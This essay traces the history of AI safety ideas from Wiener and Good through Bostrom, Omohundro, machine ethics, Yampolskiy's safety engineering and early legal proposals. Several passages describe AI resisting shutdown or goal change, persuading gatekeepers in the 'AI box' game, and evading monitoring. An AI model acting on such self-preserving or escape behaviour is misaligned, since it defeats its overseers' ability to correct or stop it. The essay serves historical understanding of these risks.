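# How AI safety emerged in the 2010s from debates over ethics, long-term risk and legislation

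## Ethics, safety and liability before 2010

AI safety is the work of preventing harm from artificial intelligence (AI), computer systems that do things that normally require human intelligence. These harms range from a driverless car running someone over to human extinction, and people in the field disagree about how much of that range the term should cover. Few people used the term before 2010. Over the next decade it spread from a small group worried about machines much more intelligent than humans to universities, companies and then legislatures.

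AI safety drew on two bodies of thought that are older than its name. Mathematicians and philosophers had written for decades about intelligent machines escaping human control, and lawyers had considered for even longer who should pay when a manufactured product injures someone. There is little sign before 2010 that the legal debate about robots grew out of the ethical one.

### Early warnings

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that, contrary to popular belief, machines can produce things that nobody put into them. His example was a checkers program that reviewed records of past games, worked out which weighting of factors such as pieces gained or lost was associated with winning, and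 then played with the new weights. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

Wiener warned that the operator of such a machine no longer understands the steps by which it reaches its conclusions, and that it acts too fast for anyone to work them out in time. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The factory works as programmed, but its owner goes bankrupt under a mountain of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He was more worried about a learning machine in charge of nuclear weapons. Its makers would have to train it on war games, because enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the scoring of the games differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points even if the nation did not survive. Wiener therefore advised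 that, before starting a machine that nobody can interrupt in time, people make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want.

Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked beside Alan Turing on German ciphers during the Second World War, asked what would happen if machines took over the designing of machines. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The paper's best-known passage, which Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, reproduces in full, runs like this:

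1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines would be better designers still, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

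Most of this follows from the definition, but the "explosion" does not, because it depends on how fast the gains shrink or grow. Suppose the first machine improves on its designers by an amount *g*, and each later generation adds *r* times the gain before it. The total is *g* + *gr* + *gr*² + …, which settles at *g*/(1 − *r*) if *r* is below 1 and grows without limit if *r* is 1 or more. Good did not estimate anything like *r* in this passage. Writing in a book of conjectures, Good (1962) did conjecture about expense. He supposed that once engineers had a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could reach that of a baby at many times the expense, and then that of a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could then teach the machine how it was built and ask it for a larger and more economical design.

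Good also considered how to control the machines. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline by Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog, 2012), quotes him in 1959 on the need to give them the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 Good explained that a power switch would not be enough, because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He proposed an association to study the matter and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat describes a 1998 biographical note he found among Good's papers, in which Good wrote that "survival" in his opening sentence should probably read "extinction". Good thought international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines.

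### Friendly AI, paperclips and drives

According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded an organisation devoted to the problem, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in July 2000. Its stated mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, so it began as a project to build such a system and only later turned to the dangers.

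Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used "Friendly AI", with a capital F, as a technical term for the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition concerns behaviour rather than inner workings, so a Friendly AI need not copy the human instinct for friendship. Yudkowsky ruled out any solution that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because it would fail as the system improved. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the system by force. The remaining option is to build a system with the right goals, which is why so much of this literature is about goals and so little is about containment.

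Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, supplied much of the remaining vocabulary. In a 2002 paper he used "existential risk" for a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, which includes futures where people survive under conditions they can never repair. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. The paper imagined one whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible. It would turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and would resist any attempt to change its goal, without bearing people any ill will.

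A system with goal X that can foresee the effects of changing itself will resist switching to goal Y, because the switch would bring about less X and so would be a mistake by its current standard. Bostrom used this argument mainly as reassurance that a superintelligence that starts out friendly will choose to stay friendly. It applies equally to the paperclip maker, so it is crucial to get the goal right the first time. He limited the argument to systems with a definite, clearly identified top goal, which humans may not have, and he recommended building superintelligence that way for stability. He thought the safest course was to build it with great care and as soon as possible, because it would probably come sooner or later and could help against other existential risks, such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

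The computer scientist Steve Omohundro generalised the point in his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*. A system that chooses actions by how much they advance its goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because switching it off makes the goal less likely to be met. This holds whether the goal is making paperclips, winning at chess or curing malaria, and even if nobody designed the system to want to survive. The system also has a reason to acquire computing power, money and raw materials, which help with nearly any goal. Burden lists the other drives as self-improvement, rational behaviour and resistance to changes of goal. Good's story about the power switch is a special case of Omohundro's argument. On this account, AI endangers people by competing with them for resources, so the Singularity Institute dismissed tales of resentful robots and named indifference as the more plausible threat.

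This conclusion depends on the assumption that the system consistently maximises something. As Burden points out, humans are the most generally intelligent species known and do not obviously behave that way, so general intelligence does not require it. Whether artificial systems would behave that way was an open question in 2008, and there was no machine on which to test it. The nearest thing to an experiment was Yudkowsky's "AI box" game, in which he played a confined AI that could communicate only by text, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper who was meant to keep it confined. The *Timeline of AI safety* records three games between 2002 and 2005, and the gatekeeper let the AI out each time. Bostrom cited the early games as preliminary evidence that confinement might fail. They are evidence that one man could persuade three people, which is perhaps a reason not to rely on gatekeepers, but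 they provide little evidence about machines.

### Machine ethics and the sceptical panel

Other researchers had more modest machines in mind and wanted to give them some capacity for moral judgment. The journalist Mitchell Waldrop introduced the name "machine ethics" in *AI Magazine* in 1987, arguing that intelligent machines would embody values whether or not their programmers intended it. In 2005, a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society of AI researchers, outlined the field. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen then published a book on the subject, *Moral Machines*, which appeared in late 2008 but is usually dated 2009.

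Wallach and Allen considered whether programmers should write an ethical theory into a machine as rules, let it learn moral behaviour from experience, or combine the two. The field's working examples were small. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson studied a system that reminds patients to take their medicine. When a patient refuses, the system must accept the refusal, remind the patient again later, or tell the doctor. The choice requires weighing the patient's autonomy against the harm of a missed dose, and the Andersons could compare the system's choices with those of ethicists. No such comparison was available for a superintelligence. Friendly AI also concerns good behaviour in machines, but on Yudkowsky's assumptions it would be catastrophic for a superintelligence to weigh duties sensibly only nine times in ten, which would be a respectable result in machine ethics. The computer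 scientist Roman Yampolskiy broke with machine ethics on roughly these grounds in 2011.

Mainstream AI researchers doubted this scenario. In 2008 and 2009 an AAAI panel studied the long-term effects of AI on society, and its members were largely sceptical of radical possibilities such as an intelligence explosion. They agreed, however, that more research on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems" would be valuable for minimizing unexpected outcomes. This was an ordinary engineering aim that did not depend on believing the paperclip scenario, and engineers already had a settled vocabulary for it.

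### What engineers meant by safety

According to *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025), the dominant meaning of safety in industry was freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, so a kettle that often burns people slightly and one that very rarely electrocutes someone may both need attention.

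Engineers can seldom remove a risk completely, and there is no universal threshold at which the remaining risk becomes "unacceptable". The threshold varies with the industry and the use, and setting it involves a value judgment. Safety also depends on context, since a kettle that is safe in a kitchen may not be safe in a nursery. International standards set out procedures for dealing with these questions. IEC 61508, for example, covers electrical and programmable electronic systems that perform safety functions. Fearnley and Habli note that firms often use compliance with such standards as evidence that they have met their legal duties.

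This approach to safety developed around machines whose workings people could understand. A nuclear plant, for example, had well-specified boundaries, known ways of failing and clear thresholds. Wiener's learning machines did not meet the first requirement, an operator who understands the process. Existential risk was difficult to assess for a different reason, because its severity is as great as can be and there are no past cases from which to estimate its likelihood. Bostrom held that even a small probability deserved serious thought given the stakes, but an engineer who agreed still had no probability to use in a risk assessment. In 2010, most people who used the word "safety" professionally meant the protection of health, property and the environment, though its meaning later became much broader.

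### Who pays for the kettle

One of the fables Wiener retold in 1960 was "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200. An official from the factory where his son works then arrives to say that the machinery has killed the son and that the company, without admitting responsibility, is sending £200 in consolation. Wiener used the story to illustrate a badly specified wish, whereas a lawyer would have focused on liability and asked whether the company owed more than £200.

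The law of accidents has two basic answers to that sort of question. Under negligence, the injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused the harm. Suppose the handle of an electric kettle comes off and boiling water scalds the user. If the maker skipped an inspection that any careful maker would have carried out, the user has a case. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand, deciding a dispute about a barge that had broken loose, put the idea of reasonable care into algebra. A defendant is careless if

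*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident without it and *L* the size of the loss. If a stronger handle costs 50 cents per kettle and would prevent a one-in-100,000 chance of an $80,000 injury, the expected loss is 80 cents, and leaving the handle weak is negligent. *P* and *L* are the engineers' likelihood and severity under other names.

Under strict liability the maker pays without any proof of carelessness. For products this usually still requires a defect, and American law distinguishes three kinds:

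- **Manufacturing defect.** One kettle leaves the factory with a cracked handle, unlike the thousands of others made to the same plan. The maker is liable for the injury even if its quality control was as good as anyone's.
- **Design defect.** Every kettle matches the plan, but the plan is bad: the lid falls open when the user pours. Courts commonly ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger.
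- **Warning defect.** The steel body gets hot enough to burn, which a buyer might not guess, and neither the label nor the instructions mention it.

Liability is strict in the full sense only for the cracked handle. Deciding whether a better lid or a clearer label would have been reasonable involves much of the same weighing of costs and risks as negligence. The European Union's 1985 directive on defective products instead uses a single test, whether the product offers the safety that people are entitled to expect.

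Lawyers call damages an ex post rule because they apply after an injury. Ex ante rules apply beforehand, such as a ban on selling kettles that have not passed an electrical test, or a licence for the factory. The economist Steven Shavell compared the two in 1984. Damages work well when the maker knows more about the risk than a regulator does, since the threat of paying leaves the choice of precautions to the maker. They work badly when the harm exceeds anything the maker could pay, or when victims are unlikely to sue, perhaps because they cannot tell who hurt them. Damages are adequate for most kettle injuries, but human extinction is an extreme case in which they would fail because no one would be left to sue.

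### Few shared authors

Hardly anyone drew that last comparison in 2010, though it is easy to draw now. A handful of philosophers, mathematicians and self-taught theorists wrote about superintelligence, around Yudkowsky's institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005. Machine ethics had its own symposium and book, though *Moral Machines* did discuss Friendly AI. Safety engineers met on standards committees. Judges and law professors dealt with product liability, mostly for cars, drugs and machine tools.

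There were exceptions. Blay Whitby published a book on the legal, moral and ethical dimensions of AI in 1996. In December 2009 the third edition of the leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, mentioned Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky for the first time. The most notable exception is Richard Posner, a federal judge and one of the best-known American writers on the economics of accident law. His book *Catastrophe* (2004) discusses at some length the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AI able to do the full range of tasks that humans can). He is the only legal scholar in the *Timeline of AI safety* between 2000 and 2009, though the timeline reflects an interest in long-term risk and may omit others. It quotes a judgment from Yudkowsky's own institute that Posner's analysis appeared to be intellectually independent of the work of Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

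Yudkowsky considered regulating AI by law in 2001 and largely rejected the idea. He expected legislators to enact whatever sounded most reassuring, such as unbreakable rules like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, and he thought these would not work. He also doubted that anyone could write a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI and let a court verify compliance. He compared this to legally requiring programmers to write modular code, which would lead those who did not understand the idea to produce code that only looked modular. He preferred informal pressure from people able to judge a project's progress. His objection is serious, but it applies only to rules imposed in advance, such as mandated designs and review boards. His discussion of regulation does not address making developers pay for damage afterwards.

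## 2010–2014: from machine ethics to AI safety engineering

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, came to AI safety from biometrics and digital forensics. In October 2011 he presented *Artificial intelligence safety engineering: Why machine ethics is a wrong approach* at a conference on the philosophy of AI in Thessaloniki, Greece, and Springer published it in 2013. The paper is eight pages long, and a good part of it is quotations from other people. In it, Yampolskiy took up Yudkowsky and Bostrom's worries, called the response to them a branch of engineering, and made recommendations to universities and funders.

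### The argument against moral machines

Yampolskiy thought the large number of recent papers on machine ethics, robot ethics and similar subjects gave a false impression of progress. Most of them did little more than argue about which moral code to install (Kantian, utilitarian and Jewish codes all had advocates). He pointed out that ethical norms are not universal, so no code could satisfy all of humanity.

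Yampolskiy then argued that even if someone did build a machine that could pass a "moral Turing test" by handling moral questions as a person would, it would sometimes act immorally, as people do, and its designers should not accept that. He concluded that people need machines that are "inherently safe and law abiding", not "full ethical agents", the philosopher James Moor's term for machines that weigh right and wrong for themselves.

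This argument has gaps. Laws differ between countries much as moral codes do, so an engineer told to build a law-abiding machine still has to ask whose law it should follow. Law does have one advantage, since legislatures and courts can settle on a rule without everyone agreeing that it is right. The point about immoral acts is a reason not to copy human conduct, but not all machine ethicists were doing that. The Andersons, for instance, compared their medicine-reminder system with the considered judgment of ethicists. The subtitle is also stronger than the text, in which Yampolskiy asked only that scientific work on safe machines supplement the philosophical discussion.

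Yampolskiy named this work "AI Safety Engineering" and presented only that full phrase as new. On the same page he described a common theme in "AI safety research", as if readers would know what that was. This wording does not support the University of Louisville's claim, in *Heading off catastrophe*, that he coined the term "AI safety", or the Lifeboat Foundation's claim, in *2025 Guardian Award Winner coined the term "AI safety"* (2025), that the term comes from the Thessaloniki paper. Yampolskiy also listed concrete work that had already begun, the earliest being a 1998 paper by the computer scientist Diana Gordon. Near the end he reported that AI safety was slowly reaching mainstream publications, perhaps because of advocacy by the Singularity Institute.

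### Hanson's case for law over values

Yampolskiy relied on the economist Robin Hanson for the idea that law could serve in place of ethics, and quoted at length from Hanson's October 2009 blog post "Prefer Law to Values". In the first of two periods Hanson considered, robots are not vastly more capable than people, and people will want them as productive partners. Hanson argued that it was most important then for both sides to accept the same law for settling disputes, so that neither resorts to predation or revolution. He thought the robots' values would matter little if they got what they wanted mainly by trade.

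Later, when robots are vastly more capable, Hanson expected people to have few skills to offer them. He compared people then to a retiree choosing a country to live in, who mostly needs the inhabitants to respect property rights. He thought people could have a long and prosperous future in whatever strange world the robots made, if the robots kept the peace with people by the same law they used among themselves.

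Yampolskiy quoted all this with approval in 2011 but soon rejected half of it in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, a journal article that expanded the Thessaloniki paper. He wrote it with Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute. They allowed that law and trade might be enough for robots of roughly human ability, particularly if the robots' minds resembled human ones, but they called Hanson's extrapolation to superintelligence incorrect. People obey the law partly because they fear punishment and partly because they gain from cooperating. A machine far more powerful than humans could evade monitoring, resist punishment and do without anything humans had to sell.

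Hanson imagined a society of robots that need law to keep the peace among themselves, which gives each of them some reason to preserve it. Yampolskiy and Fox imagined a single intelligence stronger than the entire state, with no peers to fear. Whether the law could protect people therefore depends a good deal on whether one system pulls far ahead of the rest or many advance together, which nobody could settle in 2012. Yampolskiy's change of mind shows slightly in the wording. He had earlier asked for machines that are "inherently safe and law abiding", but he and Fox asked for machines that are "inherently stable and safe", preferably with mathematical proof of their safety.

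### A proof for every generation

Yampolskiy had made provable safety the new field's "grand challenge" in 2011. A machine as good as a human engineer at designing intelligent systems can design its successor, which can design the next one, and so on through thousands of generations without human help. Any safety mechanism people built into the first version must still work in the last. Ideally, each generation would produce a proof of its own safety for outsiders to check.

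Some arithmetic, which is not in the paper, helps to explain why he wanted proof. Suppose that each redesign has an independent chance ε of breaking the safety mechanism without anyone noticing. The mechanism then survives *n* redesigns with probability

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a thousand, which would be a good record for complicated software, the mechanism has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 redesigns and less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000. Testing can make ε smaller but cannot show that it is zero.

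Yampolskiy reported the objections to his own challenge. One was that the number of design errors grows with a system's complexity, perhaps exponentially, and that a single bug in a self-improving system would void every guarantee. Another was that a fault could arise after the design was finished, through failing hardware or a short circuit.

Yampolskiy and Fox added a difficulty from mathematical logic, Löb's theorem. Under this theorem, if a formal system *T* that can express ordinary arithmetic can prove the sentence "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true", then *T* can also prove *P*. So if *T* could prove "if *T* proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it could also prove 0 = 1 and would be inconsistent. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove, for every sentence, that the sentence is true if the system proves it.

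This matters for a machine choosing its successor. Suppose the machine reasons in *T*, and its successor will take any action that it can prove safe in *T*. To approve the successor in advance, the machine would have to establish that any action proved safe in *T* really is safe, but such general trust in *T*'s proofs cannot be justified within *T*. Yampolskiy and Fox wrote only that the theorem "may" rule out such proofs, and they mentioned tentative efforts to find a way round it.

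The joint paper also changed what had to be proved. Yampolskiy had asked for a safety mechanism without specifying what kind. The joint paper ruled out any rule or constraint on behaviour, because a superintelligent system could probably outwit it. It argued that the system must want to cooperate, so it must have safe goals from the start and keep them. The researchers who wanted to confine a powerful AI to sealed hardware and limit its communication mostly agreed that this could only be a temporary measure. By 2012, AI safety engineering had moved very close to Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's project of building a system with the right goals.

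### Review boards and possible bans

Yampolskiy wanted restrictions on research in the meantime. He pointed out that the law already bans or limits human cloning, some experiments on people and animals, and the development of chemical and biological weapons. He put research on AGI in the same class and called it unethical, though he had no objection to software that sorts mail or checks spelling. He argued that a true AGI could outcompete people in every domain and make them unnecessary, and that it might be conscious, in which case experiments on it could cause suffering.

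He proposed boards like those that review medical research. A team of AI experts would read each proposal and decide whether the project was limited to a system for one domain or might lead to AGI. Projects that might lead to AGI could lose their funding or face a partial or complete ban, with a possible exception for work on safety and control.

The argument about suffering fits badly with the next part of the paper, where Yampolskiy denied that machines should have rights because they cannot feel pain, or can at least be designed to feel nothing. He also objected that software is easy to copy, so intelligent programs would soon make up most of the electorate if they were given the vote.

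Yampolskiy and Fox softened the proposal. They called AGI research "without careful safety design in advance" unethical, and the mildest measure open to a board was now simple supervision. They also strengthened the case for the proposal with two precedents. Institutional review boards have overseen social and medical research at American universities since the 1970s and have regulated experiments despite limited formal powers. In 1975, biologists at the Asilomar conference drew up safety rules for recombinant DNA, including a ban on cloning pathogens, and scientists have largely followed them even though breaking them could give a competitive edge.

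Both precedents concern people who work in recognised institutions and need grants, colleagues or journals. Yampolskiy himself doubted that AGI would come from such people. He said in a later interview that as hardware became cheaper, single inventors and small teams would become able to build it, and that he would not be surprised if the first one came out of a garage. University review boards have no authority over such independent developers.

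### Safety engineering as product design

In that interview, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), asked Yampolskiy how safety engineering differed from machine ethics. Yampolskiy answered that machine ethicists were trying to build an artificial ethicist able to judge people, possibly in matters of life and death. He said that people could not take that power back once they had given it away, and could not punish the machine for its mistakes. In safety engineering, he said, designing an AI system is like designing a product, "where your only concern is product liability", and the question is whether the system strictly follows its formal specifications. As an example, he contrasted a fully autonomous military drone, which has to decide which humans deserve to die, with one that can find possible targets but leaves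 the decision to fire to a person.

A lawyer would have found Yampolskiy's remark about liability odd, because strictly following a specification prevents manufacturing defects but not design defects, such as the kettle lid that falls open. Wiener's bottle factory also followed its instructions. A company concerned only with product liability would still have to ask whether the specification was reasonable, and for a machine with wide powers, that raises the questions about values that Yampolskiy hoped to avoid. He did not discuss who should pay for harm, under which rule, or whether the prospect of paying would make developers more careful. He seems to have wanted to contrast a tool, whose maker is responsible for what it does, with a moral agent that is responsible for its own actions.

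Muehlhauser objected on other grounds. He thought the two approaches were complementary. Safety engineering might be enough for relatively limited systems like those of the day, but its constraints would not hold a fully autonomous machine with general intelligence, so people would need to make sure that such a machine's goals matched their own. Yampolskiy conceded that safety engineering could work only on systems that were not fully autonomous, but he concluded that fully autonomous machines could never be safe and that nobody should build them. He considered safety engineering the best that anyone could do.

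He gave several reasons:

- Human values are inconsistent and keep changing, so nobody can program them into a machine.
- Even if people had a fixed set of values, they could not verify that a system more intelligent than themselves would keep to it while rewriting itself. The best available proof would be probabilistic.
- An intelligent machine might come to see its concern for humans as a bias and remove it, as some people brought up to serve God later give up their faith.

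Muehlhauser, a former Christian, granted that people do this, but replied that rationality is relative to goals. If a machine valued human flourishing for its own sake, reasoning better would give it no reason to stop. He thought humans were poor evidence here because their minds are not organised around a clear set of final goals. He accepted that some rational agents would change their goals in some circumstances, and hoped that researchers could identify those circumstances and prevent the change.

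Part of this disagreement is about how safe a system must be. Yampolskiy complained that people would at best end up with a "probabilistically safe system", but that is true of everything engineers have built. Muehlhauser asked whether people could make the risk small enough to be worth taking, especially if others were about to switch on less safe machines. Yampolskiy's demand for certainty makes more sense when everything could be lost, but no design could meet it.

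His position was also hard to reconcile with the article he wrote with Fox, in which they challenged scientists to build systems that provably retain human-friendly values. In the interview he called every step toward Friendly AI impossible. He said people could conceivably refrain from building autonomous machines, as the Amish or North Koreans probably would, but that forcing similar restrictions on everyone was neither practical nor desirable. When Muehlhauser asked whether this left any winning option, Yampolskiy said he saw no permanent, completely safe one.

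### A more demanding machine ethics

Muehlhauser had already set out his view at length in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012). Like Yampolskiy, he and Helm started from philosophers' failure to agree on a moral theory, but they concluded that machine ethics needed much more work.

They asked readers to imagine a genie that will return in fifty years and demand a consistent set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe for ever. The genie has two important properties. It has enormous power, so it finds efficient methods that nobody expected, and it takes its instructions literally, without common sense. Muehlhauser and Helm thought that a superintelligent machine would share both. They then tried out one instruction after another:

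- **Maximise pleasure.** The machine might fill the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating its best moment endlessly.
- **Minimise human suffering.** It might painlessly kill everyone.
- **Satisfy human desires.** People's desires are inconsistent and conflict with those of others, so it might find it easier to rewire everyone to want nothing except to lie on the ground.
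- **Obey fixed rules.** If the rules are separate from the machine's goals, it will treat them as obstacles and look for ways round them. If they are part of the goals, programmers must define words such as "harm" and "human" exactly.
- **Learn from examples.** The machine may learn the wrong lesson. They repeated a well-known story about an army's neural network that seemed to recognise tanks among trees but had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones.

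These are thought experiments, and Muehlhauser and Helm did not claim to have ruled out every theory. Among others, they left out the Andersons' preferred approach, which was based on several competing duties. For firmer evidence they turned to psychology. In a 2005 experiment, researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces, asked which was more attractive, and sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the one they had rejected. Few noticed the swap, and the rest readily explained why they had preferred the face they were given. If people are so unreliable about a choice they made a moment ago, programmers can hardly get a specification of human values by asking people for one.

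Muehlhauser and Helm suggested working from the values people would have if they knew more and had thought through their preferences, an idea Yudkowsky had proposed for AI in 2004. This might remove some contradictions in people's values and leave room for moral progress. They admitted that nobody knew whose values to start from, how far different people's values would converge, or whether a computer could carry out the procedure. Their proposal was a research programme for philosophers, neuroscientists and economists, and engineers could not yet use any of it.

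### Mortgages and toasters

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011), a draft chapter for a Cambridge handbook, covers both ordinary software and superintelligence. It opens with a hypothetical bank that uses a machine-learning algorithm to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues, alleging racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible, because the algorithm never sees an applicant's race. Yet the bank's approval rate for black applicants has been falling, and when investigators submit ten equally qualified applications, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

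"The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a hypothetical bank whose mortgage algorithm approves fewer and fewer Black applicants, even though it isn't given their race. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to find out why. If it is a decision tree, which is easier to inspect, an auditor might discover that it was using the addresses of applicants who had lived in very poor areas. Bostrom and Yudkowsky concluded that systems that take over social functions need to be transparent, predictable to the people they affect, and hard to manipulate.

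They also asked whether the programmers or the end-users should take the blame when an AI system fails. They left the question open but saw that people might use the system to avoid blame. An official may be able to override the system, but if the official is blamed for a bad override and the machine is blamed for everything else, it is safest for the official's career never to override it. This was the closest anyone in this group came to the lawyers' problem of who pays. The opaque neural network makes that problem harder, since an injured person who must prove carelessness needs to find out what went wrong.

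Much of this was familiar to engineers. Designing a robot arm that does not crush passers-by, they wrote, raises no more of an ethical problem than designing a flame-retardant sofa. They thought AI would depart from ordinary engineering when it became general. The designer of a toaster imagines bread and a heating element, and makes that combination safe. The toaster has no representation of its purpose, so it may set fire to a cloth that someone puts in it. Even the chess computer Deep Blue had gone beyond designs that rely on foreseeing each case. Its programmers had good reason to expect that its moves would tend towards winning positions, but they could not predict the moves themselves, because a program limited to moves they could think of would not have beaten the world champion.

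An AGI would act in thousands of settings that its designers had not imagined, so they could not list its safe behaviours in advance. They would instead have to specify safety in terms of consequences and check what the system was trying to achieve. Bostrom and Yudkowsky concluded that ethical thinking must itself become a subject for engineers. This conclusion largely undermines Yampolskiy's division between engineers who make safe products and philosophers who argue about right and wrong.

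They also warned that even a machine that faithfully preserved present values could be a disaster, because people today presumably have moral blind spots. If Archimedes had built a lasting machine with the moral code of ancient Greece, it would have treated slavery as acceptable forever.

### The first proposals for governments

Eighteen months before the Thessaloniki conference, John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, published *Accelerating AI* (McGinnis 2010). He drew on the Singularity Institute's writings to argue that the United States government should fund Friendly AI and leave AI research otherwise largely unregulated.

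McGinnis opposed restrictions on AI because he thought they would be hard to enforce. AI had become central to military power, he argued, and if the United States gave it up, other countries would have a greater incentive to develop it. Regulation would end up "empowering the worst nations on earth". A treaty would not help, because nobody could verify compliance. There are many routes to powerful AI, and a researcher can work on it in a garage, whereas a nuclear bomb depends on relatively few technologies and takes large facilities to build. Even a ban within one country would be hard to enforce, he thought, because the research would be so profitable. He also dismissed the computer scientist Bill Joy's proposal that researchers take an oath against dangerous work. Many would refuse, governments would overrule others, and those who tried to keep the oath could not tell which discoveries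 would eventually lead to dangerous systems.

McGinnis regarded the existential danger as manageable. He argued that humans seek power because evolution favoured ancestors who put themselves and their relatives first, and that an AI need not share that history. He accepted that a machine might harm people through indifference, but thought this much easier to fix than malevolence because programmers could make it give weight to human values. Muehlhauser and Helm later devoted most of their chapter to explaining why nobody knew how to do that.

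McGinnis argued that the government should support Friendly AI through research grants like those the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, already awarded. He reasoned that officials did not know enough to write detailed requirements for a Friendly AI, and that they could not offer a prize without a clear and measurable target. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose projects that promised both to advance AI and to provide suitable safeguards. The programme would start small and grow if it worked. McGinnis noted that the Singularity Institute also thought a ban infeasible but, unlike him, seemed to want the government to stay out altogether.

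The weak point in McGinnis's argument is the race it assumes. He hoped that friendly systems would keep a head start in computing power and help guard against the others, but if AI is as easy to develop as he claimed, it is not clear why that lead would last. He acknowledged that success was not guaranteed. The verification problem he raised applies particularly to bans and licences. A court can award damages after an accident without first inspecting every garage where AI might be built, though it can do little about a hostile state. McGinnis remarked that AI had received little attention in legal scholarship. In the one article he singled out, published in 1992, Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee.

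### Sorting the proposals

By 2014 there were enough proposals to need a catalogue. Sotala, who worked with MIRI, and Yampolskiy compiled one in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), which cites more than 300 sources. They divided the proposals into actions by society, external constraints on an AGI, and designs that would make an AGI safe from within. They sorted the actions by society into five groups and gave a verdict on each.

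| Proposal | Examples | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Wait, because AGI is remote or harmless | Requires confidence in claims that are hard to defend |
| Integrate AGIs into society | Shared property law; taxes on machine output to support people | Works only if some AGIs are already safe and progress is gradual |
| Regulate research | Review boards, a treaty, public funding for safety | Generally supported, though the best method is unclear |
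| Enhance people | Connect brains to computers, or copy minds into them | Might turn out to be useful |
| Relinquish the technology | Ban AGI research or limit computer hardware | Not viable |

Sotala and Yampolskiy held that doing nothing about AGI risk would be reasonable only for someone confident that AGI is very remote, that it poses no major risk, that no useful work is possible yet, or that human extinction would not matter. They compared the problem with asteroid impacts, which people think worth studying even though, on a pessimistic estimate, one that threatens civilisation happens only once in 100,000 years, about a 0.1% chance per century. They thought AGI considerably more likely to arrive in the next century. Expert forecasts disagreed so much that the two distrusted confident predictions in either direction.

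Sotala and Yampolskiy classed Hanson's proposal as integration. His supporters argued that machines might leave human property alone, since younger people could join together to take the wealth of the old but do not. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that people might still be unable to earn enough to live on, as happened with British working horses, whose number fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924. Every horse could have stayed employed at some wage, but that wage would not have paid for its feed. Clever machines might also respect property rights while persuading people to accept ruinous bargains. Society would eventually need safe AGIs to enforce the law against unsafe ones, so they thought it made more sense to work on building safe AGIs first.

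Sotala and Yampolskiy classed the review boards that Yampolskiy and Fox had proposed as regulation, along with two other proposals. Posner had suggested a federal board with the power to forbid scientific projects that created an undue risk to human survival. Grant Wilson had made possibly the most detailed proposal, a treaty under which a body of experts would decide whether a line of research raised a "reasonable level of concern". States would then have to regulate the research or even suspend it. Sotala and Yampolskiy listed McGinnis's grants as an alternative to regulating AGI development.

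They listed many obstacles. One uncooperative country could defeat a global agreement, and fear of losing the race might provoke a nuclear first strike. Interest groups would lobby, and researchers who thought the fears exaggerated might obey only the letter of the rules. Two other writers on AGI, Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, had pointed out that no clear line separates narrow AI from AGI, a serious problem for a review board whose main job is to tell them apart. They suggested that governments might act only after an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made the prospect of AGI impossible to ignore, and that by then there might be too little time to negotiate a treaty.

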